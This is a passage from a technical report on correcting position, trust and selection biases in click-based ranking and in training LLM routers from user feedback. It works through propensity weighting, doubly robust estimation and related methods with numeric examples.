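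In the example, the company could keep A at rank 1 and B at rank 4, or swap them. The ranker picks the order with the lower score. With raw clicks, the current order scores 300 × 1 + 150 × 4 = 900 and the swap scores 150 × 1 + 300 × 4 = 1,350, so the ranker would leave A on top. With weighted clicks, the current order scores 300 × 1 + 600 × 4 = 2,700 and the swap scores 600 × 1 + 300 × 4 = 1,800, so the ranker would correctly move B up.

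The correction also makes the estimate noisier. Over repeated batches of 1,000 searches, B's clicks would typically vary by about 11 either side of 150, and counting each click four times makes that about 45 either side of 600. If users examined B's position only 1% of the time, B would get about six clicks, and one more or one fewer would move the estimate by 100. A common remedy, called clipping, sets a minimum propensity, for instance by treating anything below 0.1 as 0.1. This makes the estimates steadier but brings back some bias.

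Joachims and colleagues examined the trade-off with simulated clicks. When data was scarce, the ranker that ignored position bias did better than the weighted ranker without clipping. With more data, the weighted ranker approached the performance of one trained on a complete set of expert ratings, while the uncorrected ranker hardly improved, because more clicks reduce random error but not bias. In the simulations, it was also safer to overestimate a small propensity than to underestimate it, since an underestimate gives a few clicks enormous weight.

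Real users also click by mistake. Suppose users who examine a relevant result click it with probability a, and those who examine an irrelevant one click it with probability b, where a is larger than b. The weighted click then averages b + (a − b) × r instead of the relevance r. If a and b are the same at every rank, this average still puts the results in the same order as r does, which is enough for ranking.

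### How to estimate propensities

We can't estimate propensities directly from an ordinary click log, because good results tend to be at the top. A high click rate at rank 1 reflects both better results and greater attention.

The most direct way to separate attention from quality is to move results at random. Suppose a result gets clicks in 30% of searches at rank 1, but in only 7.5% when it is swapped with the result at rank 4. Its quality is the same in both places, so only attention can explain the drop, and users must examine rank 4 a quarter as often as rank 1. This ratio is enough for comparing rankings, because multiplying every rank's propensity (the probability that users examine it) by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best. But swaps give some users worse results, especially when they move the best result far down the page.

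Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, found a way to avoid this drawback. Most search engines have used several rankers, either one after another or side by side in A/B tests, and those rankers often put the same result in different places. Suppose three rankers each handled a third of the traffic and placed a certain document first, second and third. The position a user saw then depended only on which ranker happened to handle the search. The company has in effect already run a random experiment, and Agarwal and colleagues call their method of using it intervention harvesting. They tested the method on a search engine for arXiv's scientific papers and on Google Drive's search, and it estimated propensities better than earlier methods.

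Intervention harvesting requires every ranker to have received the same mix of searches and users. An A/B test with random assignment ensures this, but rankers used one after another may receive different mixes, because searches and users can change over time. The position-based model also assumes that attention falls off down the page in the same way for every search, but people looking for a particular website may scan the page differently from people exploring a topic. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends the method to propensities that vary with the context of the search.

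A third approach, joint estimation, needs no change in the rankings. An algorithm estimates how relevant each result is, uses those estimates to calculate the propensities, uses the propensities to improve the relevance estimates, and repeats. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2021) explain in *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* that this is circular, because accurate propensities require accurate relevance estimates, and relevance is what the ranker was supposed to learn. If the relevance model consistently undervalues some kinds of result, the algorithm can wrongly attribute clicks on those results to their position.

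In *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025) used a language model to estimate relevance on Viator, a travel site owned by Tripadvisor where live experiments are scarce and planned months ahead. GPT-4o-mini scored the results of 8,439 logged searches from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared click rates at different positions among results with the same score. Viator shows its results in a grid, and in the second row attention rose by about 10% from the third cell to the fourth rather than falling, perhaps because the fourth is at the edge of the screen. A ranker that used these estimates of attention matched the existing one on a standard measure and beat it by about 2% on a measure that gives more weight to bookings from further down the page. Both comparisons used old logs, and the method assumes that the language model's score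 captures all the information about relevance that the existing ranker used.

### Trust bias

Inverse propensity weighting works despite mistaken clicks as long as they are equally common at every rank. When the Cornell experiment swapped the top two results, students looked at both and still often clicked the worse one when it came first, which suggests that mistaken clicks are not equally common at every rank. The tendency to click a result wrongly because the search engine placed it highly is called trust bias.

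Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved that weighting cannot remove this bias, except in an unlikely special case. In their model, the probabilities a and b from the discussion of mistaken clicks vary with the rank k. If γ is the probability that the result is relevant, then

P(click) = pₖ × [aₖ × γ + bₖ × (1 − γ)] = αₖ × γ + βₖ

where αₖ = pₖ × (aₖ − bₖ) and βₖ = pₖ × bₖ. The term βₖ is the rate of clicks that even a completely irrelevant result would get at that rank.

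Suppose that users click every relevant result at rank 1 and also half of the irrelevant ones, but click only relevant results at rank 4. Result A, which is relevant in 300 of 1,000 searches, gets 300 correct clicks and 350 mistaken ones, or 650 in all. Result B still gets 150. After weighting, A has 650 and B has 600, so the worse result stays on top.

Dividing A's clicks by a larger number would not solve this, because the right divisor depends on the relevance being estimated. At rank 1, a result with a relevance of 0.3 gets 650 clicks but should have 300, so it needs a divisor of about 2.2. A result with a relevance of 0.6 gets 800 clicks but should have 600, so it needs a divisor of about 1.3. A useless result gets 500 clicks but should have none, which no divisor can produce.

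The solution is to subtract the expected mistakes before dividing. Mathematicians call a combination of scaling and shifting an affine transformation, hence the name affine correction:

corrected click = (c − βₖ) / αₖ

A click c at rank k averages αₖ × γ + βₖ. Subtracting βₖ and dividing by αₖ leaves γ, so the estimate is unbiased. In the example, αₖ and βₖ are both 0.5 at rank 1, and A's corrected total is (650 − 500) / 0.5 = 300. A result that appears at a trusted rank and gets no click receives a negative score, which offsets the mistaken clicks it collects at other times. If users at some rank are equally likely to click relevant and irrelevant results, clicks at that rank contain no information about relevance. In that case αₖ is zero, and the formula can't be used because it would divide by zero.

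Position bias is a form of unfair sampling, since clicks are missing where users never looked. Trust bias is closer to a wrong target, because users did look at the result but their clicks still don't accurately reflect its relevance. Weighting can make up for missing clicks but cannot remove false ones. The affine correction can remove them, given the rate of false clicks at each rank. That rate is usually estimated jointly with relevance, so each estimate depends on the other. Vardasbi and colleagues showed in 2021 that wrong values leave the correction biased even with unlimited data. Their alternative groups results that users are equally likely to examine, then separates the click rates in each group into two clusters, one for relevant results and one for irrelevant ones. This method doesn't require a relevance model, but the same search must be repeated many times before the clusters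 separate.

### What a missing click means

It is tempting to read a click as a vote for a result and a missing click as a vote against it. Result B shows how misleading this can be. Without trust bias, its 1,000 searches divide as follows:

| | User examined B | User did not examine B |
|---|---|---|
| B was relevant | 150 (clicked) | 450 (no click) |
| B was irrelevant | 100 (no click) | 300 (no click) |

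The user rejected B in only 100 of the 850 searches without a click. B was what the user wanted in 450 of the 850.

The weighted estimate of a ranking's score avoids this problem because it uses only clicked results. But *Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) points out that common methods of training a ranker compare each clicked result with the unclicked ones and push the clicked result higher. Many of the unclicked results are relevant but unseen, so the ranker learns to rank them lower, even if the clicks are weighted perfectly. The problem is worst when position bias is strong and correction is most needed, because more relevant results then go unclicked.

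Wang and colleagues therefore weight unclicked results as well, in proportion to their propensity. A missing click at rank 1, where the user almost certainly looked, counts nearly in full as evidence against the result, while one at rank 10 counts for little. The method still treats some relevant results as negative examples, but mostly with small weights. It improved rankings on standard test collections and on search data from Gmail.

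### Did correction work at scale?

Early evidence from real users was encouraging. In 2016, Joachims and his co-authors tested their weighted ranker on a search engine for scientific articles. They trained it on about 7,200 clicks from three weeks of use, with propensities estimated from a week of random swaps. To compare two rankers, they mixed both sets of results on one page and counted which ranker's results got more clicks. The weighted ranker won 87 searches and lost 48 against the hand-tuned ranker then in use, and won 95 and lost 60 against a ranker trained on the same clicks without weighting. Many other searches in both comparisons ended in a tie.

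Most later studies relied on simulated clicks. Researchers took search results that experts had rated, generated clicks on them with a click model, and checked whether a correction could recover the ratings from those clicks. These tests show that the mathematics works when the click model is true, but a method is almost guaranteed to do well if the simulated clicks follow the model it assumes.

Researchers made a much harder test possible by releasing logs of more than 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu, recorded in April 2022. The release also included expert relevance ratings for the results of about 7,000 further searches. The researchers found that none of four standard corrections clearly beat a ranker that ignored bias. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) doubted this result, partly because the original experiments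 had used fixed propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's data. A random ordering of the rated results also scored higher than every ranker tested, and over a fifth of the documents were placeholder entries without real content.

Hager and colleagues cleaned the data, estimated the propensities in four ways, and retrained the rankers. The four estimates were broadly consistent and showed strong position bias, so there was bias to correct. The researchers then measured how well each ranker predicted clicks and how well its order matched the experts' ratings.

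Every correction that could be tested on click prediction improved it, but the rankings' agreement with the experts hardly changed. Some corrections produced small gains on some kinds of input, others produced none, and inverse propensity weighting in some cases made the ranking significantly worse. Decisions unrelated to bias mattered much more, such as which features described each result and whether the ranker learned to score results one at a time or to compare them within a list.

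The gap was clearest in whole language models trained as rankers. The table shows three of these models that scored results one at a time. The two-tower model learns a result's relevance and the effect of its position at the same time.

| Correction | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | Match with expert ratings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.227 | 7.251 |
| Two-tower model | 0.218 | 7.456 |
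| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.222 | 6.296 |

The ranker with inverse propensity weighting predicted clicks better than the uncorrected one but agreed less with the experts. Its score for agreement with the experts was 6.296, below the score of about 6.69 for a random order. Among rankers that compared results within a list, the uncorrected one scored highest, at 8.478, compared with 7.450 for the one with inverse propensity weighting. Each figure comes from a single model, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

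BM25, an old formula, beat all the smaller rankers that Hager and colleagues trained on clicks. It scores a document by how often the search words appear in it, adjusting for rare words and long documents, and learns nothing from users. When the researchers gave a ranker the BM25 score as an input and trained it on clicks, its rankings matched the experts' judgments less well than BM25 did alone.

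Several possible explanations are consistent with the theory of correction. The rankers trained on the ten results that users saw, but the experts also rated documents from much further down, which were probably far less relevant. Only 12.7% of the searches that the experts rated appeared in the training data. Baidu's users may behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model assumes, although simulations suggest that even a simplified correction should help a little in that case. Hager and colleagues also estimated the propensities from changes in position that were probably not random, unlike the swaps of 2016. Finally, Baidu is only one search engine, and other researchers reported better rankings there after they accounted for features besides position, such as the height of a result on the screen.

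The remaining explanation is that clicks and expert ratings measure different things. A ranker can learn exactly how position affects clicks, and so predict them better, without learning what an expert would call relevant. The experts may also be wrong, since, as Joachims and his co-authors noted in 2016, they have to guess what the user meant by a search. Their live test counted clicks, so it could show only that users preferred the weighted ranker's results. Hager and colleagues call for collecting clicks and expert ratings on the same searches. Without both, nobody can tell whether the corrections failed to recover what Baidu's users wanted, or recovered it but the experts wanted something else.

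## Which of these biases reach a router through its users?

Search engines let users pick from a list of results, while chat assistants usually show a single answer, often from a model the user didn't choose. The user can accept the answer, complain, switch models or leave. What a router learns from users depends on how the product presents its answers and on which users react.

### From a faulty answer to a switch

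Suppose a model gives a faulty answer. For the log to record a switch because of the fault, the user must know that another model exists, notice the fault, and think that switching is worth the trouble. Let e be the probability of a fault, k the probability that the user knows about another model, n the probability that such a user notices the fault, and a the probability that a user who has noticed it switches. Then

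P(switch because of a fault) = e × k × n × a

The table applies this to two invented groups who get faulty answers equally often.

| | Programmers | People with tax questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is faulty (e) | 20% | 20% |
| User knows about another model (k) | 90% | 50% |
| User notices the fault (n) | 80% | 20% |
| User switches (a) | 50% | 30% |
| Switches per 10,000 answers | 720 | 60 |

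The programmers switch twelve times as often, although the model performed equally badly for both groups. Real groups may also differ greatly. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, the most fluent users visibly complained after failures about five times as often as the least fluent, and switches may follow the same pattern. There seems to be no published figure for how many users know they can switch.

A gap like this can change the routing. Suppose a reasoning model halves the fault rate, so each group gets 1,000 fewer faulty answers per 10,000. The programmers then switch 360 fewer times, but the other group only 30 fewer. If the operator's cost setting requires at least 100 fewer switches to justify the reasoning model, only the programmers get it, although both groups would benefit equally.

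Statistical correction can deal with part of this. Some users notice a fault but don't know about other models or can't be bothered to switch, so their dissatisfaction is missing from the log. Dividing by k × a would correct for this if the operator knew those probabilities. Users who don't notice the fault are satisfied and would say so in a survey, so a low n makes the target itself wrong. Only checking the answers would reveal the faults these users missed.

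### Who gives feedback

Few users press a feedback button. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant and found 65 uses of the dislike button. It also counted 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, which it treats as signs of dissatisfaction, though some users may just have wanted another version. The users had all volunteered their logs for research, so they may have been unusually willing to help. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports a similarly low rate for Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, where 372 users rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

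Few users give explicit feedback, and those who do differ from the rest. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of recommendation feeds, cites earlier findings that explicit feedback over-represents expressive people and that users are less willing to give it on complex tasks than on entertainment. If chat users behave the same way, feedback will be scarce on complex requests, where a reasoning model is more likely to help.

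Serious faults may also go unreported. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes usability tests in which participants readily chose the thumbs buttons when an answer was unhelpful or irrelevant. When the problem was potentially harmful or seemed technical, some of them first looked for another way to report it.

Dissatisfied users may be more likely to respond than satisfied ones. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates this with assumed response ratios of up to ten to one, in data where 62.5% of the answers were satisfactory. If 5% of satisfied users and 50% of dissatisfied ones responded, 1,000 users would give about 31 positive ratings and 188 negative ones, so only 14% of the ratings would be positive. The same paper cites feedback rates in commercial products that differ between groups of requests by a factor of 10 to 30,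 so the twelvefold gap in the invented example is not extreme.

### Search biases and their counterparts

Each bias from search has a rough equivalent in routing, but none of them carries over exactly.

| In search | In a product with a router | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| A high rank | The default model, or the left or top answer in a pair | A results page also shows the alternatives, but a default answer usually appears alone |
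| Trust in the ranking | Trust in a label such as "Thinking" | Results can trade places, but a label stays with its model |
| A result nobody scrolled to | A model nobody tried | The result was on the page all along, but the untried model never wrote an answer |
| A missing click | No complaint and no switch | Searchers often haven't seen the result, but chat users have usually seen the answer |
| No close counterpart | Waiting for the answer | All the results on a page arrive at about the same time |

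The way a product presents a model may strongly affect how much people use it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application whose users could switch models at any time. They used GPT-4.1 far more than any other model, yet it ranked below GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 when users compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-4.1 may have been the default, and it had been available longer than the other two.

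Nobody seems to have measured how much a label such as "Thinking" affects users' judgements. Public comparison sites can't show this, because they hide the models' names until after the vote. An operator could find out by showing the same answer under different labels to randomly chosen users, although this would mean misleading some of them.

Users may see an answer without reading it. The mouse movements that Chang and colleagues recorded could help show how far a user got in the text, which is roughly equivalent to whether a searcher examined a result. This would show which faults the user had a chance to notice, but not which ones they recognised.

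After a switch in the middle of a conversation, a model may also look better or worse depending on which model it takes over from, an effect that a results page lacks. LMArena, the comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena, lets people continue after a vote with two new models, which both build on the winning answer. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in these later rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline was smaller when another Gemini model had written the previous answer.

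### Position in paired comparisons

Position bias can be very strong when a product shows two answers. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension that shows two suggestions, one above the other. Users accepted the top one 86% of the time, although the order was random. Some may have done so out of habit, because they pressed Tab to accept the top suggestion and Shift-Tab to accept the bottom one. But they took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top one, which suggests that most weren't acting automatically. Those who chose the bottom one took 9 seconds, and longer still when the two suggestions were similar.

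These timings fit the cascade model of search, in which people start at the top and stop at the first acceptable result. If the programmers chose this way, a vote for the top suggestion shows only that it was acceptable, not that it was better than the other one.

Random order prevents this bias from favouring any one model, but it also makes the models look more alike. Suppose that a share s of users always take the top suggestion and the rest choose on merit. The better suggestion is on top half the time, so

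s + (1 − s) / 2 = 0.86

and s is 0.72. If one model is better than another in 70% of cases, it will win only 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.7 = 55.6% of the votes. A router trained on these votes would underestimate the gain from the better model, and might decide that it isn't worth the extra cost.

Position bias doesn't appear in every set of votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two answers side by side, and found that the answer labelled A won 49.94% of the time. People who visit a site to compare models have more reason to read both answers than programmers who want to get on with their code. The programmers were also much less likely to vote, casting 11,604 votes on more than 4.5 million suggestions.

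### Length, formatting and tone

Users also respond to how an answer looks. In Scale AI's data, answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Longer answers may be more complete, so this may not all be bias.

Researchers try to separate presentation from quality with a method called style control. It predicts each vote from the two models' strengths and from the visible differences between their answers:

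P(A wins) = σ(βA − βB + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Here βA and βB are the strengths of the two models, and each Δ is a difference in style, such as how much more bold text A contains. Each γ measures how strongly that difference affects the vote, and the function σ turns the total into a probability. *RSI Arena* (2026) notes that LMArena has applied style control to its leaderboard by default since May 2025.

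On Compar:IA, using one standard deviation more bold text than the rival answer raised an answer's odds of winning by 11%. That would raise an evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 52.6%. The same increase in length raised the odds by 8.3%, and in variety of vocabulary by 16.8%. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that length mattered far more than formatting on LMArena, with a coefficient of 0.238 against 0.029 for headers and 0.014 for bold text. The two sites' figures can't be compared directly because they are scaled differently. Long answers also tend to contain more formatting, which makes the effects of length and formatting hard to separate.

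Tone matters as well. Arena (formerly LMArena) found that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But its analysis was observational, so the more positive answers may have been better in other ways.

Small effects add up when a model has a consistent style. Style control moved 36 of Compar:IA's 116 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places. But the adjusted ranking agreed no better with independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings, since nobody can tell how much of the preference for formatting is bias and how much reflects better answers.

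The preference for length also reverses in some settings. In about 3,000 votes on edits to code, Arena found that users tended to prefer shorter responses. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) found that programmers preferred shorter explanations in chat, while language models acting as judges preferred longer ones. In Hong and colleagues' data, where people saw one answer at a time, excessive length was the most common type of failure. An operator who learned a length correction from general paired votes and applied it to programming could make the router's bias worse.

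### Waiting for an answer

The effect of delay on users' choices is difficult to separate from the effect of the model that causes it. Two search results can be swapped without changing their content, but a reasoning model is slow wherever its answer appears. Some comparison sites remove the difference in delay by holding back the faster answer. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a site that shows both answers only when both are ready, so that users don't choose one for its speed.

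This precaution assumes that users prefer fast answers, but they sometimes rate slow ones more highly. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer from GPT-4o to begin. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer. Many participants took the delay as a sign of deliberation, though the longest waits frustrated some. The delay didn't change how often people sent prompts or copied text, so a router trained on those actions would not have picked up the effect.

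Scale AI also found that slower answers won more votes, after allowing for length and formatting, but this may be because slow models gave better answers. In contrast, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that people rated slower virtual characters as less competent and were less willing to talk to them again. On Copilot Arena, the longer programmers waited for a pair of suggestions, the less likely they were to accept either.

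The effect of delay therefore seems to depend on what people are doing. A pause may look like careful thought when someone wants advice, but it interrupts a programmer who is typing. An operator also risks penalising the reasoning model twice for the same delay if users' reactions already penalise slow answers and the router's cost term also includes waiting time.

### ImplicitRM: learning from users who don't react

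*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ImplicitRM, a method that trains a reward model on actions such as clicking or copying and is designed to correct for missing reactions.

A copied answer is probably good, but an uncopied answer may be good or bad. People often copy a useful fact into a document, but they rarely copy a line from a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. The log therefore has no true negatives, meaning answers that the user definitely disliked. A model that treated every uncopied answer as bad would learn to undervalue casual conversation.

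ImplicitRM sorts cases into four groups by whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was "active", meaning inclined to copy a good answer in that situation.

| | Active user | Passive user |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the answer | Copied | Not copied |
| Disliked the answer | Not copied | Not copied |

The log identifies only the group that copied. For the rest, ImplicitRM estimates probabilities. Let p be the probability that a user likes the answer and t the probability that the user is active. If the user didn't copy the answer, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

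w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The numerator is the probability that the user liked the answer but did not copy it, and the denominator is the total probability of no copy. Suppose p is 0.6. For a factual question with t = 0.9, w is 0.06 / 0.46, or 13%, so a missing copy is strong evidence that the user disliked the answer. For a casual conversation with t = 0.1, w is 0.54 / 0.94, or 57%, so a missing copy is almost no evidence either way.

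The training objective uses these probabilities as partial labels. For each answer, ImplicitRM minimises

−[w × log p + (1 − w) × log(1 − p)]

with w set to 1 if the user copied the answer. An uncopied answer to the factual question thus counts as 13% good and 87% bad. A second network learns t in the same way. Training alternates between working out the group probabilities from the current estimates and using them to improve both networks.

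Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that this objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one they would get if they knew what every user liked. In the factual example, 54% of users copy the answer and count as 1, while 46% don't and count as 0.13, so the average is 0.6, the true value of p. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct, that users copy only answers they like, and that, for a given request and answer, whether a user is active doesn't depend on whether they like the answer.

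The first requirement is hard to meet because the group probabilities depend on p, which the method is supposed to learn. The copy rate gives only the product p × t, so a rate of 54% fits p = 0.6 and t = 0.9 as well as p = 0.9 and t = 0.6. The objective treats the two networks identically, so it can't determine which has learned preference and which activity. Search engines have the same problem separating relevance from attention, but they can resolve it by swapping results.

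In tests on three public datasets, ImplicitRM explained more of the variation in the true labels than any of 15 other methods. The table shows the share explained, known as R². The simple method, one of the 15, treats every uncopied answer as bad.

| Dataset | Simple method | Best rival | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

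ImplicitRM's advantage over the simple method was greatest when few satisfied users acted. The researchers also used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.93 when trained with ImplicitRM, 0.91 with the best rival and 0.84 with the simple method.

However, the researchers simulated copying in these experiments by randomly hiding some of the positive labels in datasets of ratings. The UltraFeedback ratings came from GPT-4. As they describe it, every satisfied user in a dataset had the same chance of copying, whatever the topic. The simulation therefore left out the difference in copying between factual questions and casual conversation that motivated the method.

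### Would it work for model switches?

Switching models is a sign of dissatisfaction, so the problem is reversed and the log has no confirmed positive examples. A user who stays may be happy with the answer or unhappy but passive. The same mathematics applies with the labels exchanged, but its assumptions are harder to defend.

ImplicitRM would have to treat every switch as a sign of dislike, but users sometimes switch for reasons unrelated to the answer. Such switches are probably more common than accidental copies, which Wang, Yang and colleagues leave to future work.

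Activity and dislike are also unlikely to be independent, because both depend on the user, and ImplicitRM's only inputs are the request and the answer. Suppose experts and newcomers send the same request equally often and get the same answer. Experts dislike it 40% of the time, and half of those who do switch. Newcomers dislike it 10% of the time, and 5% of those who do switch. The overall switch rate is (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05) / 2, or 10.25%. The average probability of being active is 27.5%, so a method that assumes independence would estimate that 0.1025 / 0.275, or 37%, of users disliked the answer. The true figure is 25%. Information about each user, such as experience or past switching, would reduce this error.

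Even with perfect estimates, the method would recover only what users liked. It could correct for users who didn't know about other models or didn't bother to switch, but it would still count a user who missed a fault as satisfied.

An operator can avoid some of these assumptions by asking users for judgements instead of waiting for users to volunteer them. Scale AI's application occasionally invites users to compare their current model with another, and they can decline only before they see the answers, so their decision to take part can't depend on how good the answers are. It can still depend on who the users are, and about 89% of Scale AI's users had studied at college or university.

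## Can off-policy correction repair a router's training data?

Suppose a company routes requests between two models, Fast and Reasoner. Half of the requests are easy and half are hard. Fast succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, while Reasoner succeeds on 96% and 70%. The company's old router sent 90% of hard requests and 10% of easy ones to Reasoner, and the rest to Fast. After 1,000 requests of each kind, its log looks like this:

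| | Easy requests | Hard requests | Success rate in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 855 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 0.895 |
| Reasoner | 96 of 100 | 630 of 900 | 0.726 |

Reasoner is better on both kinds of request, but Fast has the higher average because it got most of the easy ones. Off-policy correction, which estimates how a new routing rule would do from data collected under an old one, can remove this bias. It divides each success by the propensity, which is now the probability that the old router chose that model for that request. For Fast, this gives 855 / 0.9 + 40 / 0.1 = 1,350 successes in 2,000 requests, a rate of 0.675. For Reasoner, it gives 96 / 0.1 + 630 / 0.9 = 1,660 successes, a rate of 0.83. These are the success rates each model would have had if it had answered every request.

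Real requests aren't labelled easy or hard, so a company can't compare the models on each kind separately. A router's input is text, usually converted into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding, and hardly any two requests are the same. The router therefore has to predict the outcomes, the old router's choices, or both.

### Weights, predictions, and both together

Let the log contain n requests. For request i, xᵢ is the request, mᵢ the model that answered it and yᵢ the recorded outcome. The old router chose model m for request x with probability p(m | x), and the new rule would choose it with probability π(m | x). Inverse propensity weighting, which works here for the same reason as in search, estimates the new rule's average outcome as

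V = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × yᵢ, where wᵢ = π(mᵢ | xᵢ) / p(mᵢ | xᵢ)

If the new rule always picks one model per request, π is 1 for that model and 0 for the others, so only requests for which both routers pick the same model count.

As in search, small propensities make the estimate noisy. Each hard request that went to Fast counts ten times, so 100 answers supply half of the evidence about Fast. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². For Fast it is 2,000² / 11,111, or 360, so the 1,000 logged answers give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones.

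Clipping propensities at a minimum of 0.2 to reduce this noise changes the estimates to 0.575 for Fast and 0.59 for Reasoner. Reasoner's lead shrinks from its true value of 0.155 to 0.015, and a small penalty for its higher cost would now reverse the choice. In *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, Oosterhuis (2022) finds it surprising that researchers emphasise how unbiased their estimators are and then clip them in experiments.

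Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of requests:

V = Σ wᵢ × yᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Dividing by the sum of the weights helps when chance sends a model more or fewer requests than expected. Suppose Fast got 120 hard requests instead of 100, and answered 48 correctly. Plain weighting would estimate its success rate as (950 + 480) / 2,000, or 0.715. The weights add up to 2,200, so the self-normalised estimate is 1,430 / 2,200, or 0.65, which is closer to the true 0.675. Unlike the plain estimate, it can't exceed 100%, but it has a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

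The direct method trains a predictor r(x, m) of the outcome for each request and model, then takes an unweighted average of its predictions for the models that the new rule would choose. The resulting estimates are steady, but errors in the predictor carry over to them. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that the predictor may be accurate mainly in cases that don't matter for evaluating the new rule. In the example, the predictor would learn about Fast from 900 easy requests and only 100 hard ones.

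The doubly robust estimator starts from the prediction and uses the weights to correct it:

V = (1/n) × Σ [ r(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ × (yᵢ − r(xᵢ, mᵢ)) ]

Here r(xᵢ, π) is the predicted outcome under the new rule. The name refers to the fact that either the predictor or the propensities can be wrong, as long as the other is right. To see why, take one model and one kind of request. Let q be the true success rate, r the predicted one, p the true propensity and p′ the estimated one. The old router picks the model with probability p, so the correction averages (p / p′) × (q − r), and the total error is

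r + (p / p′) × (q − r) − q = (r − q) × (1 − p / p′)

The error is zero if r = q or if p′ = p. Suppose that for Fast on hard requests, the predicted success rate r is 0.60 when the true rate q is 0.40, and the estimated propensity p′ is 0.2 when the true propensity p is 0.1. The error is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, half the error of either the direct method or weighting alone. But if p′ were 0.02, the error would be 0.2 × (1 − 5) = −0.8, and the estimated success rate would be −40%, which is impossible. A small error in the estimated propensity of a rare choice can therefore do more harm than using no weights.

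Dudík and colleagues found that the doubly robust estimator outperformed both of the methods it combines throughout their experiments. A more recent test on language models, in *Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), was less favourable. Khosravi and Huo took a benchmark that records every model's score on every prompt and simulated a log from a selective router. They then used each estimator to pick a model for each group of prompts. The table shows how far the quality of those picks, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below that of the best possible picks.

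| Estimator | Exact propensities | Estimated propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.033 | 0.038 |
| Doubly robust | 0.036 | 0.044 |
| Direct method (no propensities needed) | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Uncorrected log | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Every correction did better than using the raw log, but the doubly robust estimator was never the best, and with estimated propensities it was the worst of the three. Some of these differences could be due to chance. A router should record the probability of each choice when it makes it, which adds almost no overhead. None of the six datasets that Khosravi and Huo studied contains these probabilities.

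### Causal LLM Routing

The most direct attempt to train a router this way comes from Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*. Each record in their data has four parts: the request's embedding, the model that answered, a quality score and the cost. Utility is quality minus λ times cost, as in the usual routing formula. Most earlier methods predicted quality and cost separately and then combined them, so errors in the two predictions could add up. Tsiourvas and colleagues instead train the router to minimise regret, the utility it loses by not picking the best model:

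Regret(f) = E[ Y(t\*) − Y(f(X)) ]

Here f(X) is the model the router picks for request X, t\* is the best model for that request, and Y is each model's utility. Y is unknown for every model that didn't answer, so the doubly robust estimator supplies estimates of the missing values.

Regret is hard to train on directly. Neural networks learn through small adjustments that gradually improve a score, but a small adjustment usually doesn't change which model the router picks, so the regret stays the same. The paper proposes two substitutes. The first labels each request with the model that has the highest estimated utility and trains the router as a classifier to predict those labels. The regret is at most the classifier's error rate multiplied by a constant.

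The second substitute has the router output a probability for each model, and minimises

Ŷ(t\*) − Σₜ Ŷ(t) × P(router picks t)

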